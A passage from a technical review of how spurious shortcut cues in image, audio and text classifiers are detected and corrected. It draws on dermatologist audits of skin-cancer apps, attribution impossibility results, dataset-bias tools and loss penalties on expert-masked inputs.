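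So explanations can contain information about a cue that people can't see in them. But the cue was "unknown" only in a limited sense, because the classifier had learned from 70 models that relied on it. An auditor who has one hospital model and no idea what its shortcut might be has no such collection. A stronger test would train the classifier on some cues and test it on others. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since one is mainly about what people can learn from explanations and the other about what a trained classifier can.

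### What attribution methods cannot guarantee

Many saliency maps come from attribution methods, which score each input feature by its contribution to the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common, both satisfy completeness and linearity. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on any method with these two properties in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

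A method is complete if its numbers φ add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of comparison cases:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − average of f.

It is linear if each feature gets the number it would get on its own whenever a model simply adds up the separate effects of its features. The reviewer wants to know whether the output would change if, say, a watermark on the X-ray changed, and neither property establishes that.

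Suppose a model's output depends only on the brightness of the watermark. If the output is 0.7 for this X-ray and 0.5 on average, completeness requires the attribution to be 0.2. That is true whether the model gives 0.7 for any similar brightness and lower values only for very different ones, or its output changes sharply with the slightest change in brightness. Another model could be just as sensitive to brightness and have an attribution of 0, because its output for this X-ray happens to equal its average.

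The theorem says that this problem is general. Take any rule that uses the attribution to decide whether the model responds to a feature near the present case. Let sensitivity be the rule's chance of flagging a model that does respond, and specificity its chance of clearing one that doesn't, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem applies to any sufficiently flexible set of models, including neural networks of moderate size. It does not apply if, for example, the reviewer knows that the model is linear.

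This is a worst-case result that might not hold for trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested it on eight standard datasets with ten networks each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test examined single pixels, while a reviewer looks at whole coloured areas, so it does not contradict the finding that saliency maps can mark a visible tag.

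Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to change the feature and run the model again. If ε is the smallest change in output worth detecting, δ is the range over which the feature varies and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change, then n runs detect a sensitive model with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ.

For a 1% change in output, a 5% change in the feature and L = 1, this is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five runs are enough for 92%. For a watermark of ten pixels, the paper's estimate is about 20,000 runs for just over 90%, because the runs needed grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Treating the watermark as a single object, either present or absent, avoids this growth. DeGrave and colleagues did something similar when they swapped the letters between two COVID-19 X-rays, but they first had to suspect that the letters were a shortcut.

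### How planted cues differ from real ones

Real cues are often less distinct than a tag or a stripe, which has a clear outline and obviously has nothing to do with bone age. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 100 features of patients, machines and imaging settings in a collection of breast MRI scans. The two strongest spurious cues were image orientation and the strength of the scanner's magnet. Magnet strength affects the whole image, so a saliency map has no specific region to mark. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that attribution methods can miss a model's sensitivity to geometric changes.

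Real cues also overlap with true signs of illness. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) gives the example of a pneumonia model that may have learned to detect catheters. A radiologist with twelve years of experience looked for such cues in synthetic X-rays generated to explain a model. Three radiologists then annotated real X-rays from the original data and found the same cues in a large proportion of them. A planted tag should have no influence on a model's output, but a catheter is a trace of treatment that may also go with more serious illness, so the reviewer has to decide how much influence it should have.

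Planted cues are also unusually strong. Adebayo and colleagues compared models that scored above 0.85 with models that scored below 0.1. They did not test models in between, and a model that uses both a chest drain and real signs of a collapsed lung could easily score in that range.

Finally, the researchers know that a planted cue exists, whereas the reviewer of a real model doesn't know how many shortcuts it has, if any, and so has no obvious point at which to stop looking.

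Most of these differences make planted cues easier to find. An explanation that fails to reveal a planted cue is therefore unlikely to reveal a subtler real one. Success with a planted cue is only weak evidence that the explanation would work in a hospital. The main exception is that experts may know how a real cue arose. They may guess that sicker patients get a certain scanner, but nobody could guess which class a researcher chose for the stripes.

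### Searching for cues automatically

If people struggle to find a cue they don't already suspect, software could suggest candidates for them to judge. One established tool, SpRAy, groups similar saliency maps in the hope that each group corresponds to a different decision rule. Delzer and Bender tested it on small datasets in which nearly all the examples followed the spurious correlation. It worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few examples broke the correlation.

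Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removes one patch of an image at a time and checks whether the patches that matter most lie outside a box around the object. This doesn't require guessing the cue in advance, but someone has to know where the object is, and the method could miss a cue inside the box, such as ink on a skin lesion.

Recent work on sound also puts the candidate cues into words. At first, researchers planted artificial cues here too. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes adding coughs to recordings of happy speech, which raised a classifier's AUC for "happy" from 0.761 to 0.943. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, instead used five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings,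 such as applause and laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips in which the target sound always came with the other sound, and another on clips in which it never did.

Four of the five classifiers trained on paired sounds did significantly worse when the second sound was missing. The one trained to recognise liquids from clips that also contained a woman's voice fell from 0.85 to 0.58 (guessing would score 0.5). The fifth, trained on dogs with a clock in the background, did not get worse and served as a control.

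The search begins with software that silences different parts of a clip to see which of them affect the classifier, and keeps the most important tenth. Six audio-language models describe the sounds in that tenth. A language model then condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into five concepts per class. A concept is kept only if at least three of the six audio models support it, and a person can read the resulting list in seconds.

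For three of the four shortcuts, the list named the sound: "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking". For birds with wind it contained only "continuous sound", so someone would have to listen to the clips. Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but that claim covers only the sounds they had chosen. The list for the applause classifier trained without laughter also contained "explosion", which was mislabelled applause, "beep", which probably came from music that had been cut off, and "crowd noise", although 21 of the 30 clips did have crowd-related labels. A reviewer who did not know which shortcut had been planted would have to investigate all of these. Four shortcuts are too few to estimate how often the method would miss one.

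In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) add a test of whether the model uses each candidate shortcut. They look for shortcuts in text classifiers, mainly on a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They chose two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, whose shortcuts on this task earlier researchers had identified, rather than planting cues themselves.

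A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The program keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. On the sentence task, this filtering and removing duplicates reduced 625 suggestions to 10. The program then edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer, and measures how the model's output changes.

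The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. For example, when the two sentences no longer shared more than two words, the predicted probability that the second followed from the first dropped by about 15 percentage points. Neither model relied on the pattern most strongly linked to a label, which was a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when this pattern was present, so a reviewer who looked only at correlations in the data would have ranked it first.

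The method can find only patterns that a short piece of code can express, which excludes most shortcuts based on topic or style. In a check of 100 edits, only 94 had kept the correct answer. When several patterns occur in the same text, the program removes them together, so its estimate of each one's effect may be too high.

In film reviews, the program found words such as "excellent" that predicted the label well, but removing them did not noticeably change the model's output for any of the 13 patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result because reviewers use such words to express their opinions, so the words are not a shortcut.

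In toxic comment detection, the edits confirmed all ten patterns in both models. Six contained words for religious, racial or other groups. A simple count of the words most associated with toxicity had produced only insults, so the program found patterns that a moderator would want to know about and might otherwise have missed. But the pattern with the largest effect consisted of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing them lowered BERT's estimated probability of toxicity by 67 percentage points. *UNMASK* lists this pattern as spurious too, although an insult is part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "excellent" is part of what makes a review positive. The software could show that the model responds to insults, but a person still has to decide whether that response is appropriate.

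## Audits of trained models by specialists

Specialists auditing a trained model do not know which shortcuts it uses, if any, because nobody has planted a cue for them to find. In 2023, the three researchers who had earlier exposed shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors worked with dermatologists to audit five classifiers that judge from a photograph whether a skin lesion is malignant (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*).

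The team extracted two of the five models, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, from phone apps that anyone could download. ModelDerm was an academic classifier, and a later version is approved for use in Europe. DeepDerm reproduced a well-known academic model that had won praise for performing about as well as dermatologists. SIIM-ISIC was a smaller version of a 2020 competition winner, with 3 networks instead of 90. The developers of other prominent classifiers declined to share their models.

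The team tested how well each classifier could tell melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it, such as moles. None did well on 282 images that became public only after the team obtained the classifiers. These results showed that the classifiers were unreliable, but not why they failed.

### Two versions of every lesion

The team trained ten generative networks, one for each of five classifiers on each of two image collections. One collection contained ordinary clinical photographs, and the other contained dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. Each network alters a picture of a lesion to make one version that the classifier rates as benign and another that it rates as malignant. Training rewards the network when its pictures look real, when the classifier gives them the requested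 score, and when the network can turn an altered picture back into the original, which keeps the changes small.

An earlier form of this technique could mislead experts. It used a second network to check whether the generated pictures looked real, but compared "malignant" pictures only with real pictures that the classifier had rated as malignant. If many of those happened to contain a ruler that the classifier ignored, the generator would learn to add rulers, and an expert would wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on them. DeGrave and colleagues compared generated pictures with real pictures of every kind, which removed the generator's reward for such changes. They also showed experts the two generated versions side by side, without the original, so that any blur or tint the generator added to both would not look like a difference.

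Next, the team screened out poor pictures. The two versions had to fall on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold, and two dermatologists checked them for visible flaws, such as marks resembling water droplets. Either dermatologist could exclude a picture. A lesion stayed in the sample only if its pictures passed for all five classifiers, so that the classifiers could be compared on the same lesions. The final sample had 92 clinical photographs and 100 dermoscopic images. It may not be typical because it includes only lesions that every network could alter convincingly.

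### What the dermatologists recorded

Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, examined the pairs independently. The software randomised which version appeared on the left and mixed the pairs from different classifiers, so the dermatologists did not know which version was "malignant" or which classifier they were auditing. They first chose the picture that looked more like a melanoma, then recorded every difference they could see and which picture showed more of it.

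For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist described the differences in free text, because a list written in advance would have contained only cues that someone already suspected. The team then merged descriptions with the same meaning, such as "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines", into a list for the remaining pairs. The dermatologists could still type in anything new. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, or about 24 hours per dermatologist for all 960.

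The team then pooled the answers. For each classifier and each kind of difference, the score is

score = (number of times an expert recorded the difference) / (number of experts × number of pairs).

If two experts each viewed 100 pairs, and one recorded darker pigment in the "malignant" version 60 times and the other 50 times, the score would be 110/200, or 0.55. The team counted a cue as pointing towards malignancy if the experts recorded it more than twice as often in the "malignant" version as in the "benign" one, and applied the same rule in the other direction.

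### What influenced the classifiers

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. It usually made a classifier more likely to predict melanoma, which matches how dermatologists interpret it. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type of image it had never trained on. Several classifiers also responded to other signs that dermatologists use, such as the number of colours in a lesion or an irregular network of pigment.

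But the dermatologists also recorded many differences outside the lesion:

| Cue outside the lesion | Effect on the classifiers | What it might reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Darker background skin | Towards malignant in clinical photographs, most often for SIIM-ISIC | Skin tone, lighting or camera settings |
| Pinker image | Towards benign for DeepDerm, towards malignant for Scanoma | Lighting or colour balance |
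| Brown spots | Direction depends on the classifier | Age or past sun exposure |
| Hair | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant in clinical photographs | Where on the body the lesion is |
| Prominent skin grooves | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Place on the body, age or sun exposure |

When the dermatologists chose the picture that looked more like a melanoma, they generally agreed with the classifier. The team measured this with Cohen's kappa,

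κ = (p − q) / (1 − q),

where p is the observed share of agreement and q is the share expected by chance. With two pictures in random order, q is about 0.5, so agreement on 80% of pairs would give a kappa of about 0.6. ModelDerm's kappa on dermoscopic images was negative, meaning that it agreed with the dermatologists less often than chance. Scanoma agreed with them best on both collections, although other classifiers were better at identifying melanomas. Agreement with experts is therefore not a substitute for measuring accuracy.

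The two versions of a lesion often differ in several ways, so the team tested one cue on its own. They chose colour because software can change it precisely, whereas no reliable method can add a feature such as an irregular pigment network without changing anything else. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 images in the dermoscopic collection and recorded how each classifier's output changed. Pinker images made DeepDerm's output more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as the dermatologists' records had indicated. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1.

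The test also showed that the pooled scores do not measure how strongly a cue affects a classifier. The dermatologists had noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but the colour shift affected DeepDerm most. A score also depends on how many images the cue applies to, which changes the generator tends to make and how easily a person can see them. For hair, brown spots and the other cues, the evidence comes only from the generated images.

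DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that experts can report only what they notice and can describe. A classifier may use patterns that have no name in dermatology, or that nobody can see, like the traces of the photoacoustic machines. The audit also provides little information about cues that rarely appear in the sampled images, and the paper gives coloured patches as an example. Nobody planted a cue as a control, so the number of cues the dermatologists missed is unknown.

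The generated pictures also did not separate skin tone from lighting, so when the background skin became darker, the dermatologists could not tell whether the classifier was responding to darker skin or to a darker photograph. Either could harm patients with dark skin, because camera makers have often tuned their products to reproduce light skin well. Better lighting instructions might help if the classifier is responding to a darker photograph, but would do little if it is responding to skin tone.

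### Sorting explanations into groups

A reviewer can also look at real images and their saliency maps, but a large collection has too many to view one at a time. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduces a tool for this problem, called SpRAy. It makes a saliency map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and measures their similarity. It then calculates numbers called eigenvalues, which describe how the maps cluster. A large gap between one eigenvalue and the next indicates well-separated groups, and a person looks at examples from each.

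A research team took a widely used collection of 9,963 everyday photographs and mapped which parts of each picture a classifier relied on. The maps for horses fell into four groups. In one group the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two it relied on a source tag in the corner of the picture, which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried. The tag probably produced two groups because its position differed between upright and landscape pictures. When the team pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

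The aeroplane case is better evidence that sorting helps. The team had already looked through a second classifier's saliency maps for all 20 classes and noticed nothing wrong. SpRAy then revealed a distinct group of aeroplane pictures in which this classifier relied on the padding, the strips that software adds at the edges to make a picture square. For aeroplanes, these strips were mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the classifier's output.

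A follow-up from the same year, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), plots each map as a point on a plane so that a reviewer can spot groups by eye. Despite SpRAy's weaknesses, Delzer and Bender know of no other broadly suitable way to sort images by the cue they contain, apart from labelling them by hand.

Recognising a tag or a blue strip takes no special training. SpRAy would be less useful for the skin classifiers because many of their cues overlap in the image. A map that marks the lesion looks similar whether the classifier responds to the lesion's darkness, its number of colours or its pigment network. DeGrave and colleagues doubt that saliency maps would have revealed most of the cues their dermatologists named.

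### A panel from several professions

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, also generated altered images, but changed one attribute at a time. They trained a generator to reproduce medical images while preserving the classifier's output, which makes the generator's internal settings more likely to represent the features the classifier uses. The software then adjusts each setting in turn, finds those that change the classifier's output most, and shows experts the same image with more or less of that attribute. This spares the experts from disentangling several changes at once, which the dermatologists had to do.

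The team applied the method to eight tasks using chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye. A panel of engineers, social scientists and a clinical specialist reviewed each attribute. The specialist, an eye doctor or a chest radiologist depending on the image, suggested what had changed, and the panel discussed why the attribute might help the classifier. Unlike the dermatologists, the panel worked towards a consensus, so the results do not show what each member would have concluded alone.

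Some attributes were familiar signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart on an X-ray, but others were more surprising. One classifier predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the eye. Its output rose when the generator added thicker eyeliner, as did the predicted probability that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a sign of sex and age.

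For chest X-rays, image exposure affected whether the classifier labeled an image abnormal, though the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. The panel suspected that the effect came from portable X-ray machines, which hospitals often use for sicker patients who cannot easily move and which produce images with more variable exposure. An engineer might have noticed the difference in brightness but not known about this practice.

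The panel's explanations are hypotheses, and some are difficult to confirm. In a classifier that predicted a patient's race, a higher collarbone made the model less likely to predict that the patient was Black. Collarbones tend to appear higher on portable X-rays, and Black patients have higher hospitalisation rates, so the panel had expected the opposite effect. It then suggested that the effect might have arisen because White patients made up a relatively large share of the portable X-rays in the training data. That may be correct, but the panel proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test, such as retraining the classifier on data with equal shares of each group among both portable and non-portable X-rays.

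Lang and colleagues also report changes that the experts could see but not interpret. Their generator works best on standardised images and can perform poorly on clinical photographs of skin, whose backgrounds, angles and lighting vary. This limits its use for phone apps like those in the dermatologists' audit.

### Hiding the evidence

Masking is simpler than generating images. If a model can still detect a lung disease with the lungs covered, it must be getting information from elsewhere in the picture. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested this for five conditions on 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish collection. They trained models on full images, on images without the lungs and on images of only the lungs. Their masks followed either the exact outline of the lungs or a rectangle around them.

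Even models trained and tested on images without the whole rectangle had an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only birth year, sex and X-ray beam direction reached 0.60. For all five conditions, models trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images of only the lungs.

This does not always prove a shortcut, because an enlarged heart remains visible when only the lungs are missing, and fluid around the lungs can lie outside their outline. To check whether the remaining picture contained legitimate evidence, the team gave 75 of the images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found 2, one of which was an enlarged heart.

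The comparison supports the suspicion that the models used something a doctor would not, but it used one reader and three images for each combination of condition and mask. The resident also found many of the full images difficult, partly because the information provided did not include the direction of the beam. A fairer test would compare the resident and the models on the same small set of images, with and without the lungs.

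The team's second task was detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, in 1,345 photographs of the retina. Doctors measure how much of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, is taken up by a central hollow called the cup. The models seemed sound on this task, with an AUC of 0.78 for images of only the disc and 0.58 for images without it. The AUC fell to 0.44 when the whole rectangle around the disc was missing. A saliency map also highlighted the disc, but it marked the edges of the photograph too, where the study's three cameras left different traces.

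Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in the images with glaucoma. This should have made little difference to a model that measured the cup relative to the disc. But even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC of the model trained only on discs to 1.0. The model was apparently using the size of the visible area, although disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. A saliency map can therefore highlight the correct region even when the model is using a feature of that region that does not indicate disease.

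The enlargement test has a weakness because cutting out the disc creates a sharp outline that a model can easily measure. Full photographs have no such outline, so a model trained on them might use the disc differently. The experiment shows why a correctly placed highlight is not enough evidence, but it does not establish which feature that model uses.

### Software that chooses what specialists inspect

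In all these audits, someone has to decide which images or attributes an expert should review. Newer tools try to narrow the choice. Depending on the tool, a warning can mean that a cue is present in the data, that the model encodes it, or that the model uses it. These findings differ because a model may not encode every cue in the data or use every cue it encodes.

G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), checks the data before anyone trains a model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe it, and ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported the publication of the study in July 2026. An earlier version for images appeared in *Data AUDIT* (2023). The tool ranks recorded attributes, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph, by two measures. Utility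 is the information that the attribute A gives about the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The tool adjusts this value for chance. Detectability measures how well a network can work out the attribute from the image. An attribute is a likely shortcut if it scores high on both. The team applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with these results:

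| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The original height and width were still detectable after the team resized every image to the same dimensions. They probably indicate which camera or clinic produced the picture, and cameras leave other traces. To estimate the damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the training images that was about as predictive of cancer as the original dimensions, then reversed its link with cancer in the test images. The AUC fell by about 0.2, which is a worst case because the mark was perfectly detectable.

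In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, one of the tool's developers, described how such a cue might arise. Images from a cancer clinic often contain rulers, which doctors use to track a tumour's growth, while images from a general clinic may not. A model could learn to associate rulers and a particular camera with cancer, and then fail on a smartphone photograph. The table does not list rulers as an attribute, but a dermatologist who saw a high score for image size might compare pictures from different clinics and would easily spot the rulers.

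Drenkow and colleagues write that their tool would have automatically found known shortcuts such as chest drains. It could have found the drains only if the data recorded which patients had them, and the original X-ray collections did not.

The results for skin colour are another reason to inspect the model as well as the data. DeGrave and colleagues used much of the same collection, which consists mostly of images of light skin. An attribute that hardly varies in the training data has low utility because it cannot help predict the label there, but it may still affect the model's output on patients who look different. The SIIM-ISIC classifier was trained only on light skin, and the dermatologists noted most often for this classifier that darker background skin shifted the output towards malignant. If skin tone rather than lighting caused this, a reviewer who followed the ranking would have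 examined skin tone last.

The software in *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses internally to represent images, contain information about an attribute such as sex beyond what the diagnosis explains. It includes more than 20 detection methods, and the team compared 13 of them. The software counts how many methods raise a warning, on the theory that agreement between methods is more reliable than any single result.

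The team checked this on artificial embeddings that contained no shortcut, and three methods raised a warning every time. Requiring at least 7 of the 12 applicable methods to agree eliminated the false alarms but would also have missed a weak artificial shortcut, which only 5 methods flagged. For chest X-rays, 6 to 8 of the 13 methods detected sex in one collection and 5 or 6 in another. Without the three unreliable methods, the counts were 3 to 5 out of 10 in the first collection and 2 or 3 out of 10 in the second, so the evidence for the second is fairly weak.

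Age and race produced identical patterns of warnings for every model. Cajas and colleagues attribute this to the methods' yes-or-no thresholds, which can hide real differences between attributes. A specialist who received only the counts could not decide which attribute to investigate first. Even a strong warning would show only that the model encodes the attribute, as the acne model did with age.

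*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to identifying what a model uses. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model for detecting fluid around the lungs relies on the patient's sex. The method compares the model's saliency map for each X-ray with those of a reference model, which learned the same task from balanced data, and a model that predicts sex. It removes the part of the pattern that the reference model explains. If the audited model still emphasises the same areas as the sex model, those areas may contain a shortcut. In this example, they were often around the shadow of the breast.

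The method then groups images with similar patterns, so that averaging does not hide a shortcut that affects only some patients. It also calculates each group's error rate and uses it to rank new images. In tests on five collections, the top-ranked fifth of images contained well over a fifth of the model's errors. A specialist with time to review only 200 of 1,000 images could therefore see more errors by reviewing the 200 ranked highest than by reviewing a random sample.

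Achara and colleagues deliberately created strong links between label and attribute, for example by giving the X-ray model nine times as many images of one sex as of the other within each class. The method also requires the auditor to name the attribute and to have enough balanced data for the reference model. Even with balanced data, one type of reference model for tissue slides was 28 percentage points less accurate for its worst group than for its best. Even when the share of errors is high, a specialist may not recognise what caused them.

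### Why a cue may be legitimate

Two errors that look the same in an accuracy figure can have different causes. In one example from the skin audit, Scanoma rated a harmless lesion as malignant because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists said they would have biopsied it. In another, the classifier made the same mistake partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. The first lesion would be hard for anyone to classify, but the second error may come from a shortcut.

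An audit can also predict failures. If new lamps made a clinic's photographs pinker, DeepDerm would probably miss more melanomas and Scanoma would probably raise more false alarms. Nobody could predict these errors from the models' accuracy on the old photographs.

Colour balance is easy to judge because nobody thinks the lighting in a photo affects the risk of cancer. Brown spots on the surrounding skin are harder. They can indicate past sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, but no established guideline uses them for diagnosis. A classifier that works alone might reasonably take them into account. But if a doctor already knows the patient's history, the cue could count twice, as in the hip-fracture study. The auditor therefore needs to know how the clinic will use the output.

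An auditor also can't simply reject every cue that doctors don't use. Lang and colleagues found that paler eyelid margins made a classifier more likely to predict high blood sugar. The panel suspected a link with blocked or damaged eyelid glands, which are more common in people with diabetes, so the paleness could be a real sign that nobody had described. Doctors' own habits can also be wrong. Sourget and colleagues note that clinicians, too, may be more likely to mistake a large optic disc for glaucoma.

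A cue that is useful in one setting can be a shortcut in another. In Lang and colleagues' eye photographs, a more prominent pale ring around the cornea made the classifier less likely to predict high blood sugar. This was odd because both become more common with age. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that referred its sickest patients elsewhere. The panel thought this might explain the result, since the older people who remained were relatively healthy. The ring might still be useful in a programme with the same referral rule, but in a general clinic it could lead the classifier to miss older patients with high blood sugar.

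## Experiments that feed expert corrections back into training

When an audit finds a cue that a model should not use, collecting cleaner data is often too slow or expensive, so researchers have tried to put the expert's judgment into training. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure as a loop. The software picks a case, and the model predicts its label and produces an explanation, such as a saliency map. If the label is wrong, the expert corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the expert marks the irrelevant part. The software adds the correction to the training data, retrains the model and picks another case. This continues until the model is good enough or the expert runs out of time.

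Ordinary labelling doesn't let an expert correct a model's explanation for its prediction. A model that detects a collapsed lung from the chest drain usually gives the right label, so an expert who can only confirm or change labels has nothing to change.

Counterexamples are one way to pass the expert's mark to the model. The software copies the image and replaces the marked part with random values or with the same part of another image, so the cue varies while the label stays the same. Schramowski and colleagues tested this on small pictures of clothing with a patch in one corner, whose shade revealed the label in the training data but was random in the test data. An uncorrected network got 48% of the test pictures right. One counterexample per training picture raised this to 82%, and three raised it to 85%. A simulated annotator supplied the marks without error.

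Nauta and colleagues also corrected the data by painting over the coloured patches in skin photographs, then retrained their classifier. The existing outlines did not always cover the whole patch, so the team enlarged them. Otherwise the painting network might have restored the patch by filling the gap with the colour of the leftover rim.

### A penalty on masked inputs

The alternative is to change what training rewards. Training adjusts a model to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and the loss normally measures how wrong the predictions are. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty for sensitivity to inputs that an expert has marked as irrelevant:

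L = − Σₙ Σₖ y(n,k) · log ŷ(n,k)

  + λ₁ · Σₙ Σ𝒹 [ A(n,d) · ∂/∂x(n,d) Σₖ log ŷ(n,k) ]²

  + λ₂ · Σᵢ θᵢ²

The symbols have these meanings:

- n counts the training cases, k the classes and d the inputs, such as pixels or measurements.
- y(n,k) is 1 if case n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ(n,k) is the probability that the model gives to that class.
- x(n,d) is the value of input d in case n, and ∂/∂x(n,d) is the rate at which the expression after it changes when that value changes slightly.
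- A(n,d) is the expert's mask. It is 1 if input d should not matter in case n, and 0 otherwise.
- θᵢ are the model's adjustable parameters, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the second and third lines.

The first line is the ordinary error. The second is the new penalty, which is zero for every input the expert has not marked. The third is a standard term that keeps the parameters small.

Take a model with two inputs: x₁ is 1 if the lung looks collapsed, and x₂ is 1 if there is a chest drain. The model multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂ and turns the sum into a probability of a collapsed lung,

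p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)).

There are two classes, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and the rate of change that the penalty needs works out as

∂/∂x₂ [log p + log(1 − p)] = (1 − 2p) · w₂.

In this example, one patient has a collapsed lung and a drain, so x₁ = x₂ = 1. The expert has masked the drain. The table compares two possible models, with λ₁ = 0.01 and the small third term omitted.

| | w₁ (lung) | w₂ (drain) | p | Ordinary error | Squared sensitivity to drain | Total loss |
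|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies mostly on the drain | 1 | 3 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 8.36 | 0.102 |
| Relies on the lung | 4 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.018 |

Both models make the same prediction, so ordinary training favors neither on this case. With the penalty, the loss is more than five times as high for the model that relies on the drain.

Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out data. That fails here because the held-out data contain the same cue, so a model trained with no penalty may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two lines of the loss are about equal in size. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value left the model no better than guessing.

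The team tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade depended on the digit during training but was random in the test. The uncorrected network got 99.6% of the training digits right but 55% of the test digits. After the team masked the patches, it got about 96% of the test digits right, as did the same network trained on ordinary digits. In a second test, the team combined measurements of flowers with measurements of breast tumours, so that the flower measurements revealed the answer. Without masking, accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the team removed the flower measurements from the test data. When the team masked those measurements during training, accuracy was almost the same with or without them in the test data. No expert took part in these tests, because the team had planted the cues and knew where they were.

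The masks don't have to cover every case. In a set of small coloured pictures, a network could separate the classes equally well by checking whether the four corners had the same colour or whether the three middle pixels of the top row all differed. It always learned the corner rule. It switched to the top-row rule when the team masked the corners in about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data. Fifty masked pictures were enough if every training step included some of them.

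Masking a cue stops the model from using one rule, but the data determine which rule it learns instead. Ross and colleagues designed their pictures so that the second rule was also valid, whereas in hospital data it may be another shortcut. Suppose that patients with drains usually also have heart-monitor cables, and that the cables are a third input in the example. A model with weights of 1 for the lung, 0 for the drain and 3 for the cables makes the same prediction for a patient with both a drain and cables, and its penalty is zero. The expert would have to notice the cables and mask them too.

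Ross and colleagues turned this behaviour into a search method for cases where nobody knows what to mask. The software trains a model, masks the inputs that model is most sensitive to, trains another, and repeats. The expert then chooses among several accurate models that rely on different inputs. On the digits, the second model recovered normal accuracy without anyone pointing out the patches. But some later models used the patches again, so the expert still has to inspect each model.

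### Leaves on agar

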